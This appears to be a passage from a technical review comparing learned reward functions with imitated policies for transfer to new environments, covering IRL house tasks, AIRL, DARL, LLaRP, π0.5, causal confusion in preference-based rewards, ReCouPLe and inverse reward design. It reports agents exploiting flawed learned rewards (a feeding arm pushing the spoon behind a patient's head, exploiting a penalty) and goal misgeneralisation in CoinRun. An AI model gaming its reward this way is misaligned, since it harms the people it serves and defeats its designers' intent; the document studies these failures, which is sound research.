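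The competing policy used the same network design, with two extra inputs: the direction the agent was facing and whether it was holding the object. Fu and colleagues trained it by behaviour cloning on the exact optimal action probabilities, which give a learner more information than ten demonstrations do.

Fu and colleagues also tested two methods based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. GAIL-Exact used the same exact planner as the learned reward, while AGILE learned by trial and error. As an upper limit, they trained a reward network directly on the true rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column is the rate in new houses divided by the rate in training.

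| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses | Share kept in new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 21% |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 84% |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 | 42% |
| Learned reward | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 | 54% |
| Reward trained on true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 76% |

The cloned policy already performed poorly in training, so the raw gap between it and the learned reward in new houses exaggerates how badly it transferred. But it also kept a much smaller share of its training performance, about 21% compared with 54% for the learned reward. That share can mislead too, since AGILE kept 84% but had performed very poorly in training.

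The navigation tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the two methods performed similarly in training, where the cloned policy completed 61.6% of them and reward learning 69.7%. In new houses, the cloned policy completed 17.2% and reward learning 39.4%, so the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 22. On the pick-and-place tasks, the cloned policy completed only 20.7% in training and none in new houses.

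Fu and colleagues suspect that the policy struggled because the commands specify only a goal, so it had to learn how language relates to the layout of each house. The network's design probably made this worse. It condenses each of the four images into a list of numbers and then adds the lists together, so a bed to the north and a bed to the south produce the same total. This matters little for a reward network, which mainly has to detect that a bed is close by, but a policy has to select which way to turn. The policy could still do well in a training house by identifying each spot from the objects around it, though that knowledge is useless in another house. Fu and colleagues used the same design for both networks to make the comparison fair, but it put the policy at a disadvantage.

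The comparison with GAIL-Exact avoids this problem, since both methods learn something that serves as a reward and both use the exact planner. They tied in training, but the reward from IRL did 8 points better in new houses. Fu and colleagues had expected this, because GAIL's discriminator does not correspond to the true reward. The result is decent evidence that how a system learns its reward affects how well the reward transfers, but it does not show how well policies transfer.

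### What the planner knew about the new house

The exact planner has a complete map of the new house and applies the reward network to the view from every position before the agent takes a step. The cloned policy receives only its current view and has no memory of earlier ones. If the bathroom is out of sight, even an ideal policy with that input would have to search for it within 30 steps. The 36.4% and the 8.5% therefore come from agents with very different information.

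When the trial-and-error learner DQN replaced the exact planner, the learned reward reached only 8.0% in new houses, half a point below the cloned policy, which is a difference of less than one task out of 173. DQN did about as badly in the training houses (8.0%) and on new tasks there (7.7%), so random exploration held it back rather than a failure of the reward to generalise.

Better exploration alone would not have been enough to make the learned reward work well. With hints from potential shaping, DQN completed 57.5% of the tasks in new houses using the reward trained on true rewards, but only 14.9% using the learned reward. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because a reward from IRL contains small spurious peaks. These hardly affect an exact planner, which takes the much larger reward at the goal into account, but a learner that has never reached the goal may settle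 on one of them. Another common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

Even with DQN, the methods had unequal access to the test house, because DQN practised there and the cloned policy did not. This is partly a real advantage of learning a reward. Practice only helps a learner that can measure its success, and nobody is there to supply the true reward in a new house. A learned reward provides a measure that a policy trained purely by copying lacks. Using it does require safe practice or a map, though Fu and colleagues argue that many indoor environments are easy to map.

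Two further experiments would have made the result much easier to interpret. The first would test a policy that receives the map as an input and can remember what it has seen. The second would start DQN from the cloned policy instead of from random behaviour, then train it on the learned reward. This would combine the two methods and directly address the exploration problem, because even a poor policy reaches the goal more often than random wandering does.

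### Moved walls and disabled legs

The theorems on disentangled rewards, those that lead to the right behaviour under other dynamics, came with experiments in which the goal stays the same and the environment or the agent's body changes. In their 2017 paper, Fu and colleagues tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations without language. Like GAIL, it alternates between training a discriminator and updating a policy. Its discriminator has a fixed form:

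D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The current policy supplies π(a|s), so the discriminator only has to learn f, which has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping. They can account for the part of an action's value that comes from where it leads in the training environment, leaving g to represent the reward itself. Fu and colleagues show that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, at the optimum g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to an added constant. After training, they discard h and the old policy and train a new agent on g in the changed environment.

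The first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the demonstrator earned a reward only for acting in state 0. The state-only version recovered the true reward and led to the optimal policy under new dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour.

In the maze with the moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on both states and actions, and GAIL's policy, favoured the training path, which the wall now blocked. The ant with two disabled legs was a harder test because it needed a new gait. An agent trained on the learned reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. It scored 130.3, while GAIL's policy, which had been nearly optimal on the intact ant, failed to move forward and scored −58.8.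 But an agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so describing the results as "optimal or near-optimal" overstates the ant result.

GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, failed on the disabled ant even with a state-only reward, scoring −43.4. It had learned poorly in most of the original environments, so it had little to transfer.

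As in the house experiments, the methods had unequal access to the new environment. Each learned reward got a new round of training in the changed maze or with the changed body, while GAIL's policy was transferred without retraining. There is little reason to expect a policy that copies a four-legged run to work on two legs. The comparison between the two kinds of reward is fairer because both got the same training in the new environment. As the theory predicted, the reward that could depend on actions reproduced the old behaviour.

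Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward, compared with the demonstrator's 1,811.2. One likely reason is that the usual reward for this task also penalises effort, which depends on the action. People's preferences can depend on actions too. Someone who wants a robot to move gently around a sleeping child cares how it moves as well as where it ends up, and a reward based only on the robot's position can't represent that.

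### Letting the reward depend on actions again

Several later methods try to learn rewards that depend on actions but not on the dynamics of the training environment. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives the shaping potential from empowerment, roughly how much an agent can influence what happens next. *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to tasks with several sub-policies, still described learned rewards as generally entangled with the dynamics and adversarial methods as only partly successful.

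Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, propose DARL, a method that addresses two faults. One is dependence on the training dynamics. DARL passes the state and the action through separate encoders and trains these to carry as little information as possible about the next state. If the discriminator has no information about where an action leads, it can't use that information to build a shaping term.

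The other fault develops during adversarial training. As the agent improves, the discriminator is trained only on good behaviour and loses the ability to recognise bad behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested this by saving GAIL's discriminators during training on Half-Cheetah and applying them to behaviour of varying quality. The final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good behaviour. An agent that starts from scratch in a new environment behaves poorly at first, so such a reward misdirects it from the beginning. DARL therefore saves the discriminator every five rounds over 500 rounds of training and averages the rewards from the 100 saved copies.

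For the tests, Luo and colleagues varied gravity between about half and nearly twice its normal strength. They trained new agents on each learned reward and measured its consistency, the share of training updates where the learned and true rewards match on whether the agent improved.

| Source of the reward | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
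| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with stored past behaviour | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A random reward would agree with the true one about half the time, so several of these rewards did worse than chance. The poor figures for state-only AIRL may not be a test of the 2017 method, because Luo and colleagues derived the reward for each earlier method from its final discriminator, whereas Fu and colleagues transferred only g. If the shaping term h was still in the reward, the theory predicts that the reward would do poorly under a new gravity.

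Agents trained on DARL's rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while the rewards from the other adversarial methods failed to train a working policy. Luo and colleagues also moved GAIL's policy into the changed environments without retraining it, and they claim only that DARL did no worse than this policy. The copied policy was therefore competitive with a learned reward, even though the learned reward came with a full round of practice. The ant experiment had the opposite result, probably because the change was of a different kind. A gait learned under normal gravity still roughly works when the robot is heavier or lighter, but no version of a four-legged run works after two legs are gone.

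DARL's results on Half-Cheetah depended heavily on how strongly its encoders were pushed to discard information about the next state. With no pressure, the agent learned well under the original gravity but learned nothing under the changed gravity. With too much, the encoders also discarded information needed to compute the reward. This is hard to avoid because a runner's speed affects the reward and also predicts its next position. A developer would have to choose the strength without knowing the new environment. DARL is designed for a limited family of changes, so it does not refute the theorem that only a reward based on state alone can be correct under all dynamics.

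### Policies that follow new instructions in new houses

The copied policies discussed so far learned from one environment or from about a thousand tasks. Policies trained on far more varied data are much stronger competitors to reward learning. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) present LLaRP, which is built on the pretrained language model LLaMA. They kept the language model and a pretrained image encoder fixed, and trained small additional networks to feed images in and read actions out. Training used 150,000 distinct instructions for moving objects around simulated houses, such as "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge."

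On instructions seen in training, LLaRP and most of the other trained policies succeeded almost every time, both in the training houses and in new ones. The cloned policy in the 2019 experiments completed only 8.5% of its tasks in new houses, but the tasks differ in a way that favours LLaRP. LLaRP chooses from 70 ready-made skills, such as going to the left counter or picking up an apple, and the simulator carries them out. The 2019 policy had to produce the route itself, and the route was different in every house. LLaRP still has to decide where to look for things, and its input includes everything it has observed since the start of the task, so it can keep track of which rooms it has searched.

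Szot and colleagues then gave it 1,000 new instructions, all in new houses. Some reworded a familiar task ("Find the round red fruit and put it in the fridge"). Others required behaviour that training had not included, such as acting on whether the fridge is open, or collecting every apple in the house when earlier instructions had always said how many.

| Agent | All new instructions | Reworded tasks | New behaviour |
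|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRP | 42% | 38% | 45% |
| Smaller recurrent policy with a pretrained text encoder | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| ChatGPT planning from text, no training on the task | 22% | 21% | 23% |
| Similar design to LLaRP, language part trained from scratch | 17% | 16% | 18% |

Pretraining on text appears to account for most of LLaRP's success. A version whose language model had not been pretrained scored less than half as much and needed about ten times as much practice to learn the training tasks, though it was also smaller. Every agent did poorly when an instruction named three objects to move, one more than any instruction in training. LLaRP became almost perfect after Szot and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 such episodes, so its design could handle the task once it had practised it.

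LLaRP is an instruction-following policy that learned by trial and error from a reward for completing a task or part of one. Szot and colleagues also trained the same design by imitation, using as many demonstrations from a finished LLaRP policy as the trial-and-error version had episodes. Trial and error gave better results at every amount of data, especially when data was scarce. This suggests that a reward can help during training even if the agent later acts without one. But both versions trained until they stopped improving, and only the trial-and-error version could try actions in the simulator, so the two had the same number of episodes but not the same amount of interaction or computing.

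### A copied policy in unfamiliar homes

Copying can also transfer well if the training data are varied enough. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to control two-armed wheeled robots. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions given the images and the instruction, so it is large-scale behaviour cloning with no reward function. At one stage, though, the researchers discarded unsuccessful episodes, which is a crude judgement of what counts as good.

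Given a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first outputs a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements for that step. The movements depend on the smaller step and what the robot senses, not on the original command. A long task in an unfamiliar kitchen becomes a series of short tasks, many of which resemble tasks from other kitchens.

Black and colleagues took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data and asked them to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They scored each task by the share of steps the robot completed over ten trials, and report consistent success on tasks that often lasted two to five minutes. Their model controls every joint and the robot's base directly, whereas Fu and colleagues' agent moved between squares of a grid.

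They also measured how the variety of training locations affected performance, using mock homes so that they could repeat the tests. They trained models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations while holding the amount of data constant, and performance generally improved with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 other locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

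This result depended on much more than the data from the 104 locations. The full model used about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources. These included robots with fixed arms, laboratory tasks, written labels for the steps of a job, and web images with captions or questions. A model trained only on the mobile robots' data did significantly worse, even when that data came from the test homes.

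Training without data from other robots hurt the model's performance on whole household tasks. Training without the web data made no significant difference on those tasks, but it clearly reduced the model's ability to pick up a named object of a kind missing from the robot data, presumably because the web data had supplied names for such objects.

π0.5's predecessor π0 was one of the models whose success fell to zero on LIBERO-PRO, after objects had moved a short distance. The two results are compatible. LIBERO's test layouts barely differ from its training layouts, so a model can succeed there by memorising positions, whereas memorised positions are of little use across a hundred homes. Success in new homes doesn't rule out other weaknesses either. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), benchmarks have found that such policies are usually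 more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and to the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting or background. A learned reward that takes camera images as input would face the change of viewpoint too. The starting positions should matter less to it, since a cup in the sink is a success wherever the cup started.

Developers have also collected far more data since π0.5. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a standard for evaluating robot policies, cites a 2026 paper on Xiaomi-Robotics-1 whose title gives a figure of over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. That is 250 times the mobile-robot data behind π0.5, although π0.5 also learned from many other robots. The number of hours is a limited guide to performance, because in the experiment with 3 to 104 locations, performance improved while the amount of data stayed the same.

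The household tests of π0.5 covered only some of the changes that matter for learning preferences. The rooms and many of the objects were new, but the jobs were similar to those in training, and success meant the same thing in every home, such as getting the dishes into the sink. The instruction contained everything the robot needed to know about what the person wanted. If one family washes its wine glasses by hand, a robot that has learned what people usually do with dishes will get this wrong until somebody tells it, and the developers did not test whether it would remember. The second set of flights posed the same problem, which more homes in the training data would not solve.

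### Equal data and equal access

None of these comparisons gives a learned reward and a policy the same data, computing and access to the new environment. Fu and colleagues' cloned policy learned from 1,004 tasks and LLaRP from about 150 times as many instructions, so the cloned policy's failure is weak evidence about what a policy can do with more data. The success of π0.5 also doesn't show that a reward network trained on the same data would have done worse.

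Pretraining makes the older results even harder to apply to newer models, because it can help both methods. The house experiments used small networks without pretraining, and even the reward network trained on the true rewards fell from 86.1% in training to 65.7% in new houses. The planner was exact, so the network must have assigned the wrong rewards in the new houses. A reward network built on a pretrained vision-language model might recognise more of an unfamiliar house, just as LLaRP handled unfamiliar wording better.

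A fair experiment would start both methods from the same pretrained model and train them on the same demonstrations and commands. It would then test them in new houses with no practice, with a fixed amount of practice, and with a complete map. Whenever the planner has a map, the policy would receive it as an input too. To learn from practice, the policy would need a measure of success, which the learned reward could supply. The comparison should also include planning time, because a method that takes an hour to plan each errand has not matched a policy that acts immediately.

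### Writing the reward instead of learning it

Szot and colleagues used a program to generate each instruction together with a reward for carrying it out, so they did not have to infer rewards from language. This takes little effort and gives exact rewards, but it works only because the goal is set before the program writes the instruction. When a person writes the instruction, the system has to infer the goal from it.

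Methods for inferring rewards from language need different kinds of data. In their survey, Luketina and colleagues distinguish methods that learn from full demonstrations, such as the one used in the 2019 house experiments, from methods such as AGILE, which learn from instructions paired with states in which the agent has carried them out. MacGlashan and colleagues' 2015 system translated commands into symbolic reward functions, which required extensive design by hand.

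A pretrained language model is another option because it already encodes much of what instructions mean. Szot and colleagues note that by 2023 several groups had used language models to supply rewards or high-level goals to learning agents, in settings based on text or on interaction with people. A model can also write the reward as program code. For "put the apple in the fridge", the code might return 1 if the apple is inside the fridge and 0 otherwise.

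Code like this depends on the state and not on the route, so it stays correct when the layout changes. A person can also read and correct it, which is much harder with a reward network. But the code needs a way to check whether the apple is in the fridge. A simulator records where everything is, whereas a robot in a kitchen needs a detector, so misidentified objects become a problem again, as in the 2019 experiments. In the house experiments, DQN also could not learn from this kind of reward, which is 1 at the end and 0 everywhere else, so the code needs either a good planner or extra rewards for partial progress. Those extra rewards can introduce mistakes of their own, like the learned rewards that gave the agent credit for reaching the right place while still holding the object.

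Correct code can still leave out most of what the speaker wants. Someone who asks a robot to put the apple in the fridge also wants the milk to stay upright, but a reward function that checks only whether the apple is in the fridge gives the full reward even if the robot knocks the milk over.

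## Reward models misled by features that coincide in training

People can often pick the better of two recordings of a robot even if they couldn't write down a rule for choosing. Someone who forgot to tell the robot not to knock over the milk will still prefer the recording in which the milk stays upright. Learning a reward from comparisons relies on this ability. But each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and a network can fit that choice using any feature that differs between the two recordings.

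### The comparison model and the tie

The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy chooser of the earlier sections with only two options. If r(A) is the total reward of recording A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For example, if A's reward is 2 higher than B's, this probability is 88%. Training adjusts the reward network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

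*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red and the smaller one is always blue. Suppose the reward is w₁ for handling a large cube plus w₂ for handling a red one. Every training comparison is then between a large red cube, with reward w₁ + w₂, and a small blue one, with reward 0, so the data don't determine how to divide w₁ + w₂ between size and colour.

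| Weights (size, colour) | Large red over small blue (training) | Large blue over small red (after the swap) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the swapped pair has the difference vector (1, −1), which lies outside the cone spanned by (1, 1). How the network ranks that pair depends on details of training unrelated to the person's preferences. A penalty on large weights, which developers often add, tends to split the difference in reward equally between colour and size. But if the input encodes colour with a number three times as large as the one for size, the same penalty assigns nine tenths of the difference to colour, and after the swap the network gives the small red cube the higher reward.

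### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

Relying on spurious features is called causal confusion. Researchers had already studied it in policies learned by imitation when *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) presented the first systematic study of it in learned rewards. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in learned rewards "reward confusion".

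Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions to produce recordings of varying quality, then used the true reward to label which recording in each pair was better. They trained a reward network on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a new agent using the network's scores as its reward.

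| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success of agent trained on it | Success of agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad behaviour than for the good behaviour of the agent trained on the true reward (45.0 against 3.4 for reaching), so poor training of the agents doesn't explain these results.

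In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings, so the signed difference between their positions fell along with the distance. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings. The network gave speed a small positive weight, and the agent folded its arm and spun it far faster than in any recording.

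Both failures occurred without a change of environment. An agent that maximises a learned reward looks for the highest-scoring behaviour, which can lead it to situations the comparisons never covered. A test set drawn from the same recordings can't reveal this problem. Agents also did far worse when the simulated people labelling the pairs chose noisily, or skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad, than when the labels were perfect, even though test accuracy was at least as high.

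Removing features irrelevant to the true reward greatly improved performance on the reaching task but didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a feature that did matter. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse.

Another of their experiments goes against the argument that scoring a scene is easier than acting in it. When the reward network had no information about the food on the spoon, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network had that information. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The network needed to know where the food was to learn the correct score, even though an agent trained on correct scores could learn to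 move carefully without that information.

### A reason with each comparison

The method of Hwang and colleagues, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, converts the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into a list ψ of the same length. A trainable network converts the recording into a third list, φ, and the reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

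φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Multiplying each part by θ gives two rewards, r∥ and r⊥, which add up to the total. In training, r∥ alone must predict the choice under the Bradley–Terry model, and a further term keeps r⊥ from explaining it. The strict variant of this term penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two recordings. The looser variant lets r⊥ differ but favours a larger difference in r∥. Both variants also limit r∥'s share of the total reward so that r⊥ keeps some information about the task.

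The split alone doesn't teach the network what "larger" looks like, because with a single task the network could represent colour along the direction ψ and still satisfy every term. Training can distinguish size from colour because the same reason recurs in tasks with opposite colours. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when it had to place it in a bin. In the two-feature example, these tasks give the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a single set of weights that fits both must put more weight on size than on colour.

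An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks gets the same comparisons, but it can learn to favour red in one task and blue in the other because each task has its own θ. A shared reason makes this harder, though a network that recognises the task from the scene could still do it. Training ReCouPLe on a single task would test this explanation directly, but Hwang and colleagues' tables contain no such result.

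The table shows the percentage of pairs of recordings that each reward model ranked correctly after the change. Random guessing would give 50%. In the "state" rows, the network receives the cubes' colour, size and position as numbers, and in the "image" rows it receives camera images.

| Test | Comparisons only, one task | Comparisons only, several tasks | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
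| Picking, colours swapped, state, 2 tasks | 54.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Picking, colours swapped, state, 4 tasks | 54.0 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 60.0 |
| Picking, colours swapped, images, 2 tasks | 16.7 | 16.7 | 70.7 | 43.3 |
| Picking, colours swapped, images, 4 tasks | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Pushing, backgrounds swapped | 23.3 | 36.7 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Picking and placing, task not in training | – | 54.7 | 66.3 | 62.7 |

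The 16.7% accuracy means the model mostly followed colour, since random guessing would score about 50%. With images, adding tasks raised accuracy from 16.7% to 53.3% without any reasons, so varied data accounts for part of the improvement. Reasons did not always help. When the robot had to pull the larger cube, both variants with reasons scored slightly lower on state input (86.0% and 86.7%) than the multi-task model without them (90.7%).

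The backgrounds come from Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In training, the better recordings of pushing had a blue background and the worse ones had a grey background, while a second task reversed the colours. The last row, also from Meta-World, tests transfer to a task with no comparisons of its own. The gain there is modest. Even when trained on the most similar task, which differed only in having a wall in the way, no model ranked more than 65.7% of pairs correctly.

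Hwang and colleagues tested the rewards by training policies on fixed sets of recordings scored by each reward model. After the colour swap, policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with the other models' rewards, especially at picking and pulling. On new tasks, Hwang and colleagues report up to twice the success of the other methods. ReCouPLe's policies also did better than behaviour cloning on the same recordings, but this is a weak test of cloning because the recordings included bad behaviour by design.

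In Meta-World, a reward model's accuracy on the changed data correlated strongly with the policy's success (0.92). Tien and colleagues had found no such link for ordinary test accuracy. A developer who wants to know whether a reward will work should therefore test it on pairs in which the features no longer coincide, which requires some idea of which features those might be.

Most of the improvement came from the restriction on r⊥. Without it, average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 87.2% to 72.6% in the two-task setting, little better than the 71% that the multi-task model reached without reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the strict variant still scored 78.3% on picking. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised its accuracy to 86.7%, and doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised it to 91.3%, compared with 69.3% for the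 multi-task model without reasons.

No person wrote these reasons, and all the robots were simulated. In the main cube experiments, every comparison came with the same correct sentence. In Meta-World, a program chose each reason from a fixed list, favouring the parts of the true reward where the better recording led by the most. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. Real reasons may also be ambiguous, as requests for flights are. Someone who says "because it took the red one" may only be identifying the cube, but ReCouPLe would treat colour as the reason for the preference.

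### Reasons and demonstrations from people

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, collected people's reasons for their preferences. They gave 36 online participants reward functions for mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight, and asked them to compare pairs of mushrooms. A third also described in words which features mattered. The method treats any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice, and adds copies of the comparison with those features' values swapped.

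In the cube example, the explanation "large red beats small blue because of its size" would yield the extra comparison "large blue beats small red". This comparison adds the missing vector (1, −1) and breaks the tie without a second task. The method works only if the system has a separate, adjustable number for each feature, which a camera image doesn't provide.

Descriptions helped Peng and colleagues learn more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. In the FlightPref game, GPT-4 converted customers' written descriptions into lists of relevant features, and using these lists also gave better results than comparisons alone. But the mushroom pairs were chosen at random, so no two features always coincided, and the study doesn't test whether human reasons keep a reward accurate after a swap. Participants who wrote descriptions did not report significantly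 more frustration, although a study with 12 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

Hwang and colleagues tested an adaptation of this method, which reached only 62.0% on picking with two tasks and state input. Their version had no separate features to swap, so it left out the step that would distinguish between features that coincide in training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the original would have done.

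Language can also narrow down what a demonstration means. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm carry a mug past a laptop and a person. A language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. Training then penalised the reward network whenever random noise in one of the other numbers changed its output. Deleting those numbers worked poorly, because the language model sometimes marked a relevant one as irrelevant.

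For the test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences that the researchers had assigned. The new method chose trajectories for unseen preferences with 44.8% less regret than a network that only takes the instruction as an input, like the one in the 2019 house experiments. With perfectly accurate marks, the reduction was 59.4%. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but the experts demonstrated assigned preferences rather than explaining their own. In work on text, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) likewise relies on a language model rather than people to identify the attributes that should matter.

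### Goal misgeneralisation

Policies can make the same mistake even when the reward in training is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed at random instead, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

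They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal. In a second experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. As with the cubes, training had not shown which of two features mattered, and the agent happened to follow colour.

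The CoinRun agent also had a critic, a network that learns to estimate future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value getting to the wall.

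Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. The incentive to learn this is small, because an agent that ignores the coin in those levels loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that minimises the largest expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible score. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when an agent approximately maximises its average reward, but not under this alternative. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the policy that the theorem describes. Both remedies need training levels that separate the coin from the end of the level, and a correct reward to score them.

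These experiments weaken the claim that rewards, unlike policies, transfer to new environments. In CoinRun, the true reward would transfer, since an agent trained on it in the new levels could learn to fetch the coin. But a reward inferred from recordings in which the coin is always at the end could just as easily be a reward for reaching the end. Practice and planning would then make the agent better at reaching the end instead of fetching the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise argues that when agents plan with a systematically biased reward model, a more accurate model of the environment can increase goal misgeneralisation.

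A reward model is easier to check than a policy, because a developer can compare its scores on swapped pairs without running a robot. It also makes it convenient to add information such as reasons, but that advantage may not last, since Hwang and colleagues suggest training policies directly on preferences and reasons, without a separate reward.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

If the data doesn't separate two features, an agent can still keep track of its uncertainty about how each affects the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that people write by hand. A designer tests a reward in the environments they have in mind, so the agent should treat the reward as evidence about what is good in those environments, not as a definition that applies everywhere.

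Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, w* for the weights that express what they want, and M̃ for the training environment. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(w̃|w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals, such as the number of squares of each terrain crossed, when the robot follows w̃ in M̃, and β is the designer's reliability. Working backwards from w̃ gives a probability for every possible w*. This is pragmatic inference in which the reward function is the utterance.

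In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer hasn't thought of lava, so its weight in the reward is 0. There is no lava in training, so no reward the designer could have written would lead the robot over it. The lava entry in φ̃ is therefore always 0, and the written reward doesn't change the agent's beliefs about lava.

Suppose each square of dirt gives a reward of −0.1, and the agent considers lava weights of −1, 0 and +1 equally likely. It can cross four squares of dirt and one of lava, or make a detour over eight squares of dirt.

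| Lava weight | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as written) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| +1 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Worst case | −1.4 | −0.8 |

A robot that follows the written reward drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average reward does too, because the possible weights on lava average to 0, the same as its weight in the written reward. Uncertainty changes the route only when the robot also plans cautiously, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward.

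In their simulations, this agent avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally. It also did so in a harder version that provided 50 numerical readings per square and no label for lava. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some lava squares then looked like the target.

Another version had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on the other. The cautious agent went to the target on which both sensors agreed. It would also choose a large red cube over a small blue one, but it couldn't choose between a large blue cube and a small red one. If the possible weights are (2, 0) and (0, 2), either of those last two cubes is worth 0 in the worst case. The agent can recognise that the choice is open, but it needs a reason or a new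 comparison to settle it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

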